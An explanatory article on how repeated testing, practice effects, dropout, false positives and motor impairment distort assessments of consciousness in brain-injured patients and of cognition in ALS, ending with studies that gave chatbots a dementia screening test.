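The false-call rates are even less certain. The 14% rate comes from one EEG analysis of recordings made without commands, while Bodien and colleagues combined EEG and fMRI results from centres that used different methods. Some of those centres compared the strength of EEG rhythms, as Goldfine's 2011 test does, but it is unclear how many of the 60 positive results depended on this. Gorenshtein and colleagues did not measure false positives in fMRI.

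No single pair of detection and false-call rates fits every centre. At the centre where 2% of unresponsive patients tested positive, the formula gives a true prevalence of minus 9% if the false-call rate is 5%. At the centre where 45% tested positive, it gives more than 100% if the detection rate is 38%, even with no false positives. Random variation may explain part of this, but the centres' detection and false-call rates probably differed too. A better estimate would need both rates from each centre, measured in patients with similar injuries.

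## Unresponsive patients: alertness, repeated examinations and recovery

The studies of brain recordings sorted patients by what they could do at the bedside, but bedside results vary too. A patient who moves a foot on request on Monday may do nothing on Tuesday. The patient may have slept badly in between, or the examiner may have mistaken a chance movement for a response. If the examinations are weeks apart, the patient's brain may also have healed.

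### The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised

The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R) has 23 items in six subscales: hearing, vision, movement, mouth movements and speech, communication, and arousal. Each subscale runs from no response, through reflexes, to more complex behaviour. On the visual subscale, a patient scores 1 for a startle reaction, 2 for fixing their eyes on something, 3 for following it as it moves, 4 for reaching towards an object and 5 for recognising one. The six subscores add up to a total between 0 and 23.

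The diagnosis depends more on particular behaviours than on the total score. In *The Repetition of Behavioral Assessments in Diagnosis of Disorders of Consciousness*, Wannez, Heine and colleagues (2017) give the example of a patient who obeys a command such as "move your feet" in at least three of four trials, which places the patient in the minimally conscious "plus" state. A patient who can use everyday objects or communicate reliably has emerged from the minimally conscious state. Relying on the total score is less accurate. In one study, using a cut-off of 8 points to separate vegetative from minimally conscious patients misclassified 7% of them.

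A patient who dozes through the examination will score low however much they understand. The examiner therefore first watches the patient for at least a minute. If the patient is drowsy, the examiner carries out an arousal protocol, which involves firmly squeezing muscles from the face down to the toes. The full examination takes 25 to 50 minutes, so a patient who is awake at the start may still tire before the end.

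American guidelines also advise clinicians to raise a patient's arousal before testing, according to Murtaugh and Shapiro Rosenbaum (2023), in *Clinical application of recommendations for neurobehavioral assessment in disorders of consciousness*. They list other obstacles besides drowsiness, most of which remain after the patient is roused. Up to 90% of these patients have spasticity, muscle stiffness that can prevent deliberate movement. Others have lost hearing, vision or the ability to understand speech, or are taking sedating drugs for seizures or pain.

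### Six examinations in ten days

Wannez and colleagues examined 123 patients at the university hospital of Liège in Belgium, most of them years after their injury. Experienced examiners gave each patient the CRS-R at least six times within ten days, while the patient's drugs and rehabilitation stayed the same. The highest diagnosis from the six examinations served as the reference.

The first examination gave a lower diagnosis than the reference in 44 patients (36%). When the researchers took the best result from the first two examinations, 24% of patients still had a lower diagnosis than the reference. The figure fell to 17% after three examinations, 9% after four and 5% after five. Wannez and colleagues therefore recommend at least five examinations within a short period, such as ten days.

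Of the 62 patients who seemed vegetative at the first examination, 22 later showed signs of awareness, including 16 who obeyed commands. Of the 28 patients first placed in the "minus" state, 16 later obeyed commands.

Healing is an unlikely explanation, because ten days is a short time for patients so long after their injuries. Each of the six examinations, taken alone, disagreed with the reference in 31% to 37% of patients, and the sixth was no better than the first. If patients had been recovering or getting used to the test, the later examinations should have agreed with the reference more often. Wannez and colleagues also analysed the examinations in reverse order, and the diagnoses rose in much the same way. With steady recovery, the best results would have come first in that analysis, and further examinations would have added little.

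The rate of disagreement depends on which patients are counted. Among the 58 patients who had a seventh examination, the first examination disagreed with the best result of the seven in 48%. The seventh examination changed only two diagnoses, so it explains little of the increase from 36%. These 58 patients must have varied more from day to day than the rest. Perhaps examiners were more likely to see patients again when their earlier results were puzzling.

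Wang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus*, separated the effect of using the CRS-R from the effect of repeating it. Doctors in Hangzhou, China, had judged 89 patients vegetative from ordinary observation and physical examinations. One CRS-R examination found that 22 (25%) were minimally conscious and that one more had emerged from that state. At least four more examinations within the week found signs of awareness in another 12, bringing the minimally conscious group to 34 (38%). The first CRS-R examination therefore identified about two-thirds of the 34, and the repeat examinations identified the rest.

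The split is only approximate because the examiners also adapted the test as they went along. They asked families what interested the patient and chose objects and sounds accordingly. A patient who responded at the fourth examination may have been more alert that day or more interested in what the examiner was holding.

### Morning and afternoon

Some of the variation follows the time of day. Cortese, Riganello and colleagues (2015), in *Coma recovery scale-r*, reviewed the records of 19 patients in an Italian rehabilitation institute, seven vegetative and 12 minimally conscious. Over 13 weeks, two examiners working together had tested each patient nine times in the morning and nine times in the afternoon, for a total of 342 examinations.

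The vegetative patients averaged 7.0 points in the morning and 6.3 in the afternoon, and the minimally conscious patients averaged 11.0 and 10.1. The difference came from the visual and auditory subscales. Even a gap of less than a point can change a diagnosis. Cortese and colleagues estimated that patients diagnosed as vegetative had a 30% chance of showing a sign of minimal consciousness at a morning examination and a 9.5% chance at an afternoon one.

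Reduced alertness is a plausible reason for the lower afternoon scores, but the arousal subscale did not contribute significantly to the difference. The subscale has only four levels, from unarousable to attentive, so it may be too coarse to register a small change. The patients ate at noon, and in some weeks they had therapy in both the morning and the afternoon, so a meal or tiredness could have lowered the afternoon scores. The examiners also knew the time of day, which could have influenced their scoring. The study excluded patients who needed the arousal protocol, so it does not show how much rousing a drowsy patient would narrow the gap.

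Murtaugh and Shapiro Rosenbaum recommend testing patients at different times of day at first, then adapting the schedule once it is clear when they respond best. This gives patients a better chance to respond, but it can also make them appear to recover when they have not changed. If Cortese and colleagues' estimates are right, a vegetative patient tested equally often in the morning and afternoon would show a sign of awareness in about 20% of examinations, and moving all the examinations to the morning would raise this to 30%. To measure recovery, the examiner has to compare scores from the same time of day.

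### When the best result counts as the truth

Wannez and colleagues used the highest of six diagnoses as the reference, so another examination could raise a patient's diagnosis but never lower it. Under this rule, any difference between examinations counts as an error in the lower result. The first examination would have "missed" some patients even if every later sign of awareness had been an examiner's mistake.

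Repeated examinations are more likely than a single one to detect a patient's ability to obey commands, but they are also more likely to produce a false report of it. If a result has probability *p* of occurring in each session, and the sessions are independent, the probability that it occurs at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where (1 − *p*)^*n* is the probability that it never occurs. A patient who can obey commands but does so in only 40% of sessions will do so at least once in five sessions with probability 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%. If examiners wrongly report a response in 5% of sessions with patients who cannot obey commands, the probability of at least one false report in five sessions is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%.

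An examiner can reduce false reports by requiring the response in two sessions. The table compares the two rules for these invented rates.

| Sessions | Genuine response seen at least once | False report at least once | Genuine response seen at least twice | False reports at least twice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | – | – |
| 2 | 64% | 10% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 78% | 14% | 35% | 0.7% |
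| 5 | 92% | 23% | 66% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 99% | 40% | 95% | 9% |

Suppose that half of a group of patients can obey commands, and each patient is tested in five sessions. If one response counts as a positive result, about 80% of the patients who test positive can obey, as can 9% of those who test negative. If two responses are required, those figures become 97% and 26%. The choice of rule depends on which mistake would do more harm. Someone deciding whether to end life support has good reason to take even a single response seriously, while a researcher counting recoveries needs the stricter rule.

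Wannez and colleagues accepted signs seen once as evidence that a patient was minimally conscious, but required signs of emergence from that state to appear twice in a row. Six patients showed signs of emergence only once, so the researchers did not count those signs. Yet 23 patients received a reference diagnosis that had appeared only once in six examinations.

Even so, mistaken sightings cannot account for all 44 patients whose diagnosis rose. If all 23 single sightings were among those 44 and every one was a mistake, 21 patients (17% of the 123) would still have had a first result lower than a diagnosis that examiners later made at least twice. Also, every patient whom the examiners considered minimally conscious at the first examination received that diagnosis again later, which would be less likely if false reports were common.

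### Where false reports come from

A patient whose feet move by themselves can appear to obey "move your feet". If such a movement followed the command in 30% of trials, the patient would pass at least three of four trials by luck in about 8% of examinations. Over five independent examinations, the chance of this happening at least once would be 35%. The minute of watching at the start helps the examiner notice such movements. A stricter check would be to run the same four trials without the command and count the movements.

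*Estimating the Minimal Number of Repeated Examinations for Random Responsiveness* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) provides some indirect evidence on how often examiners make this mistake. The researchers gave 100 patients up to 13 CRS-R examinations within 20 days, and stopped testing each patient as soon as a result showed minimal consciousness. They identified 59 patients in the first round and 6, 5 and 3 in the next three. The other 27 stayed negative in all nine remaining rounds.

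Those last nine rounds included 243 examinations, none of them positive. A false-report rate of 5% would have produced about 12 positive results on average, and the chance of none would be about one in 260,000. The rate for these patients was therefore probably well below 5%. It may have been higher for other patients, because those with misleading movements would probably have tested positive early and left the study. The examiners also knew that everyone they were still testing had failed before, and may have expected another failure.

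Yang and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how many examinations are enough. They put the chance that a minimally conscious patient responds in any one examination at 81% after a physical injury to the head and 85% after other injuries, and recommended six examinations for the first group and five for the second. But patients who are missed once are harder to detect than the average suggests. Of the 73 patients who eventually responded, 14 did not respond in the first round. If each of them had an 81% chance of responding in the second, about 11 should have responded, but only six did. Using an average *p* in the formula therefore overstates how much repeated examinations help the patients who most need them.

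Examinations done close together may also share the same problem. A patient who is heavily sedated all week will do badly in all five, so the results provide much less evidence than five independent examinations would. For a patient who understands commands but cannot move at all, *p* is zero, and no number of bedside examinations will detect that understanding. Repeated brain recordings might detect it, but false calls build up over those repeats too, as they did over seven runs of the EEG vibration test.

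### Recovery with and without amantadine

When examinations are weeks apart, a higher score may reflect a real gain in capacity. About half of the patients who have been in a vegetative state for four weeks after a head injury regain consciousness within a year (Giacino, Whyte and colleagues, 2012, *Placebo-Controlled Trial of Amantadine for Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*). A doctor who starts a treatment during this period will often see an improvement even if the treatment has no effect.

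Giacino and colleagues tested amantadine, a drug approved for Parkinson's disease and influenza that doctors often give to patients with disorders of consciousness. They enrolled 184 patients who had suffered a severe head injury 4 to 16 weeks earlier and were vegetative or minimally conscious. They randomly assigned 87 to amantadine and 97 to an identical-looking placebo for four weeks, then followed both groups for two weeks without treatment. Assessors who did not know which patients had received the drug scored them every week on the Disability Rating Scale, which runs from 0 to 29, with higher scores meaning greater disability. Both groups began at about 22.

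Both groups improved significantly during the four weeks, but the amantadine group improved faster, by 0.24 points a week (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.41), or about one point over the whole period. At the end of treatment, 19% of the amantadine group and 32% of the placebo group still had scores in the vegetative range.

A before-and-after study of the amantadine group alone would have made the drug look much more effective than the comparison with placebo did, because it would have included recovery that also happened without the drug. At the start, hardly any patient could consistently follow commands, speak intelligibly, answer yes-or-no questions reliably or use objects. Four weeks later, between 26% and 44% of patients showed each behaviour that Giacino and colleagues tracked, depending on the behaviour and the group. Many patients on placebo regained these abilities, though fewer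 than on amantadine.

In the two weeks after treatment ended, the placebo group continued to improve by 0.44 points a week, while the amantadine group's improvement slowed to 0.14. By the sixth week the average scores were similar. If amantadine had produced additional lasting recovery, the treated patients should have kept their lead. The results fit better with a temporary boost on top of ordinary healing. Losing that boost would have offset much of the continued healing, so the treated patients kept improving, but more slowly.

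But the trial does not rule out a lasting benefit. Five of the six behaviours were still more common in the amantadine group at week six, though the gaps had narrowed. Treatment lasted only four weeks, so the trial cannot show what several months of it would do. Giacino and colleagues also could not tell how much of the benefit came from greater alertness, because alertness and thinking usually recover together. *Amantadine for Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2012), a letter to the journal, objected that the trial had not shown whether the difference was large enough to matter to patients.

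Later evidence is mixed. *Pharmacological treatments in disorders of consciousness* (Saleh, Seyfzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 randomised trials of drugs for these patients, 11 of which tested amantadine. Several of those 11 found a benefit. Two trials from 2024, in patients whose injuries were not caused by a blow to the head, found no significant difference from the comparison group, but with only 14 and 37 patients they could easily have missed a difference. *Use of amantadine in traumatic brain injury*, a meta-analysis of six studies with 426 patients, found that amantadine improved scores on a coma scale after a week but made no significant difference to overall outcome.

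Other trials in Saleh and colleagues' review also show why a comparison group is needed. In a 2024 trial of modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, more than half of the treated patients improved by a clinically meaningful amount, but so did about a third of those on placebo. In a 2025 crossover trial, 50 patients were more likely to become more alert after the stimulant methylphenidate. Saleh and colleagues had concerns about bias in 12 of the 22 trials and concluded that the evidence does not yet show which drug works best.

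### A sleeping pill that wakes a few patients

Zolpidem is a sleeping pill, but doctors have reported that it temporarily restores consciousness in some patients. The effect appears and disappears within hours, so ordinary healing is less likely to explain it than to explain a change over several weeks. The main alternative explanation is the variation between examinations that Wannez and colleagues measured.

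Whyte and colleagues (2014), in *Zolpidem and restoration of consciousness*, tested 84 patients who had been vegetative or minimally conscious for at least four months. Each patient took a single dose of zolpidem and, on a separate occasion, a placebo. Caregivers ran the test and professionals repeated it, and neither group knew which the patient had taken. Four patients (4.8%) definitely responded to the drug. With so few responders, the true share could be from about 1% to 12%. Their responses included following commands, trying to communicate and using objects, and typically lasted one to two hours. Nothing in the patients' characteristics or medical histories predicted who would respond.

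In *Effect of zolpidem in chronic disorders of consciousness* (2013), researchers first tested 60 patients without a placebo, using the CRS-R before a dose of zolpidem and again an hour later. Twelve patients (20%) improved, but the average score of all 60 fell. Those 12 improvements don't show that the drug helped, because if scores go up and down by themselves, some patients will improve within an hour of taking anything. Only one of the 12 improved enough to suggest a new diagnosis, by using objects correctly, and the improvement did not return when the researchers retested the drug against a placebo in that patient.

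A longer before-and-after study produced much higher figures. In *Impact of zolpidem in the treatment of prolonged disorders of consciousness*, Cassidy and Ravindranathan reviewed the records of 75 patients who took zolpidem every day for about eight weeks. They counted 50 patients (67%) as responders, of whom 29 reached the minimally conscious "plus" state and 21 emerged from the minimally conscious state.

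This is 14 times the rate in the crossover trial, but the two figures measure different things. Whyte and colleagues looked for a change within hours of one dose, while Cassidy and Ravindranathan counted patients who rose to the "plus" state or beyond over several weeks, a period in which some may recover without treatment. A daily dose might also have effects that a single dose does not. The patients who improved had averaged 6 points before treatment, compared with 3 for the others. They may have responded better to the drug or been more likely to recover anyway. Cassidy and Ravindranathan accept that only a controlled study can show whether zolpidem caused the improvement.

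Zolpidem can have a large effect in the patients who respond to it, even though few did in the crossover trial. *Changes in cerebral metabolism in patients with a minimally conscious state* describes a 37-year-old woman whose brain had been starved of oxygen 18 months earlier. She followed commands inconsistently, but after taking zolpidem she followed them every time, used objects properly and communicated reliably. She was also taking amantadine and several other drugs. If any of these had been started recently, it would have been hard to separate their effects from zolpidem's in a before-and-after report. Comparing zolpidem with a placebo while the other treatment stays the same avoids this problem.

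*Common resting brain dynamics indicate a possible mechanism underlying zolpidem response* describes a man who had been minimally conscious for two years after a car accident in which he nearly drowned. With his first dose of zolpidem, he regained speech and communicated accurately. He then took it three times a day for five years. Between doses his answers were slow and his speech was badly slurred, but on the drug he was alert, started conversations and could throw a ball across the room with a baseball pitcher's grip. An improvement that returns with repeated doses over years is much harder to explain as coincidence than a single improvement would be. He could not have relearned language in an hour, so he must have retained much of his knowledge of it during the two years when he could not show it.

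## ALS: tracking thinking as speech and movement fail

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) is the most common form of motor neuron disease. It gradually weakens the muscles, and many patients eventually lose the ability to write and speak. About half also develop problems with thinking or behaviour, according to *Measuring reliable change in cognition using the Edinburgh Cognitive and Behavioural ALS Screen* (Crockford, Newton and colleagues, 2018). These problems commonly affect language, understanding of other people, and executive function, which covers planning, switching between tasks and holding back a wrong response. Doctors need to know about them because they can affect a patient's ability to consent to treatment or plan end-of-life care.

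To learn whether a patient's thinking is getting worse, doctors have to repeat tests over months or years. Meanwhile, the patient's movement declines, which lowers the score on any test that depends on speech, writing or speed. Practice raises scores, and the most severely affected patients stop coming, which makes the remaining group's average look healthier than the original group's. If a group's average stays level for two years, the patients' thinking may be stable, or practice and dropout may be hiding a decline.

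### Subtracting the time it takes to write

In a verbal fluency test, a person has a fixed time to say or write as many words as possible that begin with a given letter. People with ALS do badly on this test more consistently than on other tests of thinking. But someone with a weak hand will write fewer words even if the words come to mind as quickly as before.

In *Verbal fluency and executive dysfunction in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS)*, Abrahams, Leigh and colleagues (2000) compared 22 patients with 25 healthy people on tests designed to allow for slow movement. They corrected fluency scores with the verbal fluency index. For this index, the examiner times the patient reading aloud or copying the words they have just produced in the test.

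verbal fluency index = (time allowed − time to read or copy the same words) / number of words

The index is the average time spent thinking of each word, so lower is better. For example, a patient writes eight words in 60 seconds and later needs 24 seconds to copy them. The index is (60 − 24) / 8, or 4.5 seconds per word. A year later the patient writes six words in 60 seconds and needs 33 seconds to copy them. The index is (60 − 33) / 6, which is still 4.5. The raw score has fallen by a quarter, but by this measure the whole fall comes from slower writing. If the patient had copied the six words in 18 seconds, the same 3 seconds per word as before, the index would have risen to 7 and the fall would have come from slower thinking.

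Abrahams and colleagues found that patients did significantly worse at written letter fluency, naming animals and inventing designs, even when scores were adjusted for slow movement. The patients had no trouble with simple word retrieval, so the problem seemed to lie in organising the search for words. Abrahams and colleagues also warned that studies without such an adjustment may have exaggerated the effect of ALS on thinking.

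In *Evidence of Social Understanding Impairment in Patients with Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, 15 patients produced an average of 39.5 words for three letters, compared with 52.3 for 21 healthy people. Their average index, which adjusts for slow movement, was 4.37 seconds, compared with 2.85, so slow movement alone does not explain the gap. Patients in *Intrusion errors during verbal fluency task in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* did worse at letter fluency and also made more intrusions (words that do not belong in the answer), which slow speech does not obviously cause.

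The index is calculated as if people stop searching for words while they write. Someone who searches for the next word while writing the current one does some of their thinking during the writing time, which the formula subtracts. Slower writing leaves more time for this overlap, so the index may stay level while thinking slows down. The index is also unstable when a patient writes very few words. If copying takes 20 seconds per word, a patient who writes two words in a minute has an index of 10, and one who writes a single word has an index of 40.

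Another way to remove the effect of poor speech is to leave out the patients who have it. *Syntactic processing as a marker for cognitive impairment in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* reports that patients telling a story used fewer words and made more errors of meaning than healthy people. The difference remained when the researchers analysed only the 23 patients without slurred speech. This works early in the disease, but later fewer patients have clear speech.

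### A test with three versions

Verbal fluency is only one part of thinking. The Edinburgh Cognitive and Behavioural ALS Screen (ECAS) also tests other parts and takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *Self-perceived quality of life, cognitive and behavioural impairment in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*. Of its 136 points, 100 are for language, verbal fluency and executive function, which ALS often affects, and 36 are for memory and visuospatial skills, which it affects less often. A total of 105 or less suggests an impairment. The screen also includes an interview with a carer about changes in the patient's behaviour.

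In *Validation of the Edinburgh Cognitive and Behavioural Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Screen*, Niven, Newton and colleagues compared the ECAS with a full set of neuropsychological tests, which found impairments in 33% of patients. The ECAS detected 85% of the patients with impairments typical of ALS and correctly identified 85% of those without them. At these rates, about one in four positive results would be wrong, so the ECAS is better for deciding who needs fuller testing than for making a diagnosis.

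Patients can speak or write their answers, which helps those who have lost only one of these abilities. However, the response format changes if a patient speaks at the first visit and writes at the third, and patients who can do neither cannot take the test in its usual form.

The ECAS has three alternate forms, A, B and C, to limit practice effects. In *ECAS A-B-C*, Crockford, Kleynhans and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 39 healthy adults to take form A three times or each form once. Everyone took all three tests in one sitting of about 50 minutes, to make any practice effect easier to detect. The 20 people who repeated form A improved significantly, gaining about 3.4 points more per test than the 19 who took each form once. Scores in the second group did not change significantly.

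The alternate forms probably prevented most of the practice effect, but the group that took different forms happened to start with significantly higher scores, which left less room for improvement. Forms B and C may also be very slightly harder than A. In separate groups of 40 healthy people, the averages were 118.5 on A, 117.2 on B and 117.1 on C. These differences were not significant, but they could hide a practice gain of about a point.

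The 2018 study used more realistic intervals. Healthy adults took forms A, B and C four months apart; 57 completed at least two tests and 51 completed all three. The average totals were 115.8, 116.3 and 116.6, with no significant practice effect.

### How large a change counts?

Even without practice, a person's score usually varies when they retake a test. The reliable change index compares the change in a person's score with the change expected from measurement error alone. Jacobson and Truax devised the basic version, and Chelune and colleagues added a correction for practice.

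On a hypothetical test, healthy people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 and rise by an average of 3 points the second time they take it. The test's reliability is 0.84, meaning that 84% of the variance in scores comes from stable differences between people and 16% from error. The error variance is therefore 0.16 × 10² = 16, and its square root, 4, is the standard error of measurement.

Both scores contain an error of this size. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up, and the standard error of the difference is √(16 + 16), or 5.66. The practice-adjusted index is then:

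reliable change index = (second score − first score − average practice gain) / standard error of the difference

Crockford's 2018 study counts an index beyond ±1.645 as a reliable change. If errors follow a normal distribution, about 5% of people would pass the limit in each direction by chance alone. Here the limits are 3 ± 1.645 × 5.66, so a patient's change counts as reliable only if they lose more than 6.3 points or gain more than 12.3.

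| Change in score | Index without the practice correction | Index with it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| +3 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.53 |
| −7 | −1.24 | −1.77 |
| −10 | −1.77 | −2.30 |

Someone who loses 7 points counts as stable without the correction but as having declined with it. A patient whose score stays the same has done 3 points worse than expected. The resulting index of −0.53 is far too small to show a decline in one person, but it doesn't rule one out. With 90% confidence, the change in that patient's capacity lies between a loss of 12.3 points and a gain of 6.3.

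Errors largely cancel out in a group average. If 100 such patients had the same average score both times, the missing 3-point practice gain would be more than five times the standard error of the average (about 0.57). This would be strong evidence of decline, provided that patients benefit from practice as much as healthy people do.

Patients with ALS may not gain as much from practice on a test as healthy people do. *Norwegian version of the Edinburgh cognitive and behavioural ALS screen* retested patients on the same form after four months. The researchers thought patients probably would not remember the answers, but that those without cognitive impairment might still improve with experience. They could not tell whether the differences between the two scores came from the illness or the test. If a stable patient gains nothing from practice, subtracting a healthy person's gain from the patient's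 second score would make the patient appear to decline.

For the real ECAS, the 2018 study found a threshold of 8.23 points in either direction for a change from form A to form B. Correcting for the small practice gain moved the limits to a loss of 7.74 and a gain of 8.72. The study recommends a rounded threshold of 9 points for clinical use. In one example, a 62-year-old man's total fell from 108 to 96 in four months, well past the threshold.

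A loss of nine points may be too small to count as a real change, because the study calculated reliability for the average of repeated tests, which is higher than the reliability of a single test. The 8.23-point limit implies a reliability of about 0.90. If that is for an average of two tests, the reliability of one test is about 0.82 and the limit rises to about 11 points. The man's loss of 12 points would still count, but a loss of 10 would not. The thresholds also come from healthy people, and patients may vary more from one visit to the next.

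### Who comes back

A reliable change index can be calculated only for patients who return for retesting. In *Temporal course of cognitive and behavioural changes in motor neuron diseases*, McHutchison, Wuu and colleagues (2023) gave the ECAS to people with ALS and related diseases every three to six months, up to five times. Of the 423 people with results, 237 took the test at least three times.

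At the first test, 8% of those 237 had a cognitive impairment, compared with 18% of the 186 who took fewer than three tests. This second group had also been losing physical function faster. Of the 186, 82 missed tests because their disease had progressed, the researchers lost contact with 50, and 49 were still taking part when the study closed early. Those 49 probably resembled the people who stayed, so the difference in impairment rates between patients who stayed and those who left because of illness may be larger than 8% versus 18%.

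Selective dropout can raise an average without anyone improving. If eight patients score 115 and two score 90, their average is 110. If the two low scorers leave and the others' scores don't change, the average rises to 115. Comparing each patient only with their own earlier scores removes this false improvement, but it cannot show what happened to the two who left.

McHutchison and colleagues followed individuals over time and found that the average total score barely changed. But 8% to 9% of them started with low scores and lost about 0.6 points a month. At that rate, a patient would take about 15 months to lose the 9 points that count as a reliable change for an individual, and many with fast-progressing disease may have left the study by then. The 18 people with a mutation in the gene *C9ORF72*, which can cause both ALS and frontotemporal dementia, lost an estimated 0.65 points a month.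 That estimate is uncertain because there were so few carriers, and its 95% confidence interval just includes no change.

Researchers can avoid dropout between visits by testing each person only once and comparing people at different stages of the disease. Neurology Reviews' *Cognitive and Behavioral Problems Increase* (2018) describes one such study, in which few patients at the final stage were free of cognitive or behavioural problems. This is hard to reconcile with the stable average in McHutchison and colleagues' study unless many of those who declined had dropped out. But the people at each stage are different, and those at the final stage also have the most difficulty giving answers.

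The choice of norms also affects who counts as impaired. McHutchison and colleagues used North American norms adjusted for age and education. With the original British cut-offs, about 35% of patients would have counted as impaired. In the Norwegian version, the cut-off is a total score below 92, so a score of 100 suggests impairment on the original scale but not on the Norwegian one.

*Early Cognitive Decline in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis and its Relation to Driving* (2025) uses the Norwegian version of the ECAS and follows patients to see whether their first score predicts later cognitive impairment or giving up driving. Driving matters more to patients than a test score does, and researchers may be able to learn whether someone still drives even if that person can no longer take a test. However, people may stop driving because of weak arms rather than poor judgement, so giving it up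 does not measure thinking alone either.

### Answering with the eyes

ALS usually spares eye movements for much longer than speech or hand movements, so several teams have converted written tests to eye tracking. A common choice is the trail-making test. In part A, the person draws a line through 25 scattered numbers in order. In part B, the person alternates between numbers and letters (1, A, 2, B and so on), which also requires switching between two sequences. The score is the time taken.

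In *An Eye-Tracking Version of the Trail-Making Test* (2013), Hicks, Sharma and colleagues let people select each item by looking at it for 0.4 seconds. Forty healthy volunteers took the written and eye-tracking versions a week apart, half in each order. For part B, times on one version accounted for 73% of the variation in times on the other (a correlation of about 0.85). For part A, the figure was only 7%. Hicks and colleagues suggest that part A needs so little thought that its times mostly reflect how well a person handles a pencil or an eye tracker. The volunteers had an average age of 28 and none had ALS, so the study could not show whether the two versions agree in patients.

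Schmitz-Peiffer, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Motor-Independent Cognitive Testing in Motor Degenerative Diseases*, tested 36 healthy people and 66 patients with ALS or Parkinson's disease. Among ALS patients with milder physical impairment, the written and eye-tracking versions correlated at 0.55 for part A and 0.53 for part B. Among healthy people, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.64. These correlations are moderate, and too low to treat a person's written and eye-tracking times as interchangeable.

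Only two of the severely impaired ALS patients could take the written test, so the researchers could not check the new version against it in the people who need it most. The study of processing speed in children with cerebral palsy had the same problem. Schmitz-Peiffer and colleagues had also excluded 44 of the 146 people they screened, for reasons including poor vision, tremor, exhaustion and failed calibration. They suspect that the severely impaired patients who remained had unusually good cognition and few problems with the equipment.

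Practice with an eye tracker also affects scores. The patients who could no longer move or speak used eye trackers every day to communicate, which probably improved their results. Other participants were still learning to use the tracker during part A. Healthy people took longer over part A with their eyes than on paper, but were faster with their eyes in part B. A patient who gets an eye tracker at home between two tests may therefore do better on the second without any change in thinking.

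Asking for speed or for accuracy also changed how long students took in *Emphasizing speed or accuracy in an eye-tracking version of the Trail-Making-Test* (Recker, Foerster and colleagues, 2022), which recorded their eye movements while they answered with a mouse.

ALS can impair eye movements. *ETMT* reports that patients are slower to start rapid eye movements and make more mistakes when they have to look away from a target. The mistakes may come from poor executive control, but a slow start lengthens any timed eye-tracking test. *The Arrows and Colors Cognitive Test (ACCT)*, another eye-tracking test, distinguished 21 patients from 21 healthy people mainly by how long they took, which could reflect slow thinking, slow eye movements or both. Schmitz-Peiffer and colleagues list severe eye-movement problems as a major limitation of their own test. They checked how accurately each person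 could look at a target, but this check can miss patients whose eye movements are accurate but slow.

Psychologists usually try to isolate switching by subtracting the time for part A from the time for part B, or by dividing B by A. Neither calculation reliably removes the effect of slow eye movements. For example, if a patient takes 40 seconds for part A and 80 for part B, and slower eye movements later add 20 seconds to each, the difference stays at 40 seconds but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.67, as if the patient had got better at switching. Hicks and colleagues found that people searched less and less during part A but searched as much at the end of part B as at the start, so part B may require more eye movements. If slower eye movements added 20 seconds to part A and 30 to part B, the difference would grow to 50 seconds and the patient would seem to have got worse at switching.

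A more direct correction would work like the verbal fluency index. The examiner could light up the same 25 items one at a time, measure how long the patient takes to look at each, and subtract the total from the time for part B. The corrected time would still include the extra eye movements that people make while searching. If the patient's eyes slowed between two tests, those movements could account for part of any increase in the corrected time.

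## Chatbots reported as impaired or in decline, 2023 and 2024

Two studies from 2023 and 2024 appeared to find cognitive impairment or decline in chatbots, which doctors also look for in patients with ALS. One compared two versions of GPT-4, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and reported that its accuracy in recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. The other gave five chatbots a screening test for dementia, and four scored below the normal range. Newer models have since replaced all the versions tested, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots. Readers can still learn from the studies by tracing where most of the points were lost.

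### A dementia test for chatbots

The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) is a set of short tasks that doctors use to look for early signs of dementia. It covers memory, attention, language, drawing, and orientation (knowing the date and where one is). The maximum score is 30, and 26 or more usually counts as normal. Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) gave the test to ChatGPT 4 and 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Gemini 1.0 and 1.5. Their article, *Age against the machine*, appeared in the Christmas issue of the medical journal *BMJ*, which traditionally fills that issue with light-hearted research.

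Dayan and his co-authors followed the official instructions but typed them instead of speaking, because some chatbots recognized speech unreliably and the team did not want to mistake those errors for cognitive ones. In one attention task, a doctor reads out a series of letters and the patient taps at every A. The chatbots received the letters in writing and marked each A with an asterisk or printed the word "tap", some only after being explicitly told to.

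The written version is probably easier, because a chatbot receives the whole series of letters at once, while a patient hears each letter once and has to stay alert for the next. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which adapts three human tests for language models, similarly acknowledges that the tests don't require memory in the way they do for people, because the earlier conversation remains available to the model.

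The drawing tasks probably became harder. A patient copies a cube, draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and joins numbers and letters alternately, as in part B of the trail-making test. Some chatbots produced a drawing only when the researchers told them to use ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. Dayan and colleagues compared this instruction to giving a patient a pencil and paper. But most patients have used a pencil since childhood and can draw a line in any direction, whereas a chatbot making ASCII art has to produce the right characters and spaces row by row.

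### Where the chatbots lost points

The published item scores show how many points each chatbot lost and on which tasks.

| Chatbot | Score out of 30 | Lost on drawing | Lost on location | Lost on recalling five words | Lost on other tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT 4o | 26 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 25 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
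| Gemini 1.0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

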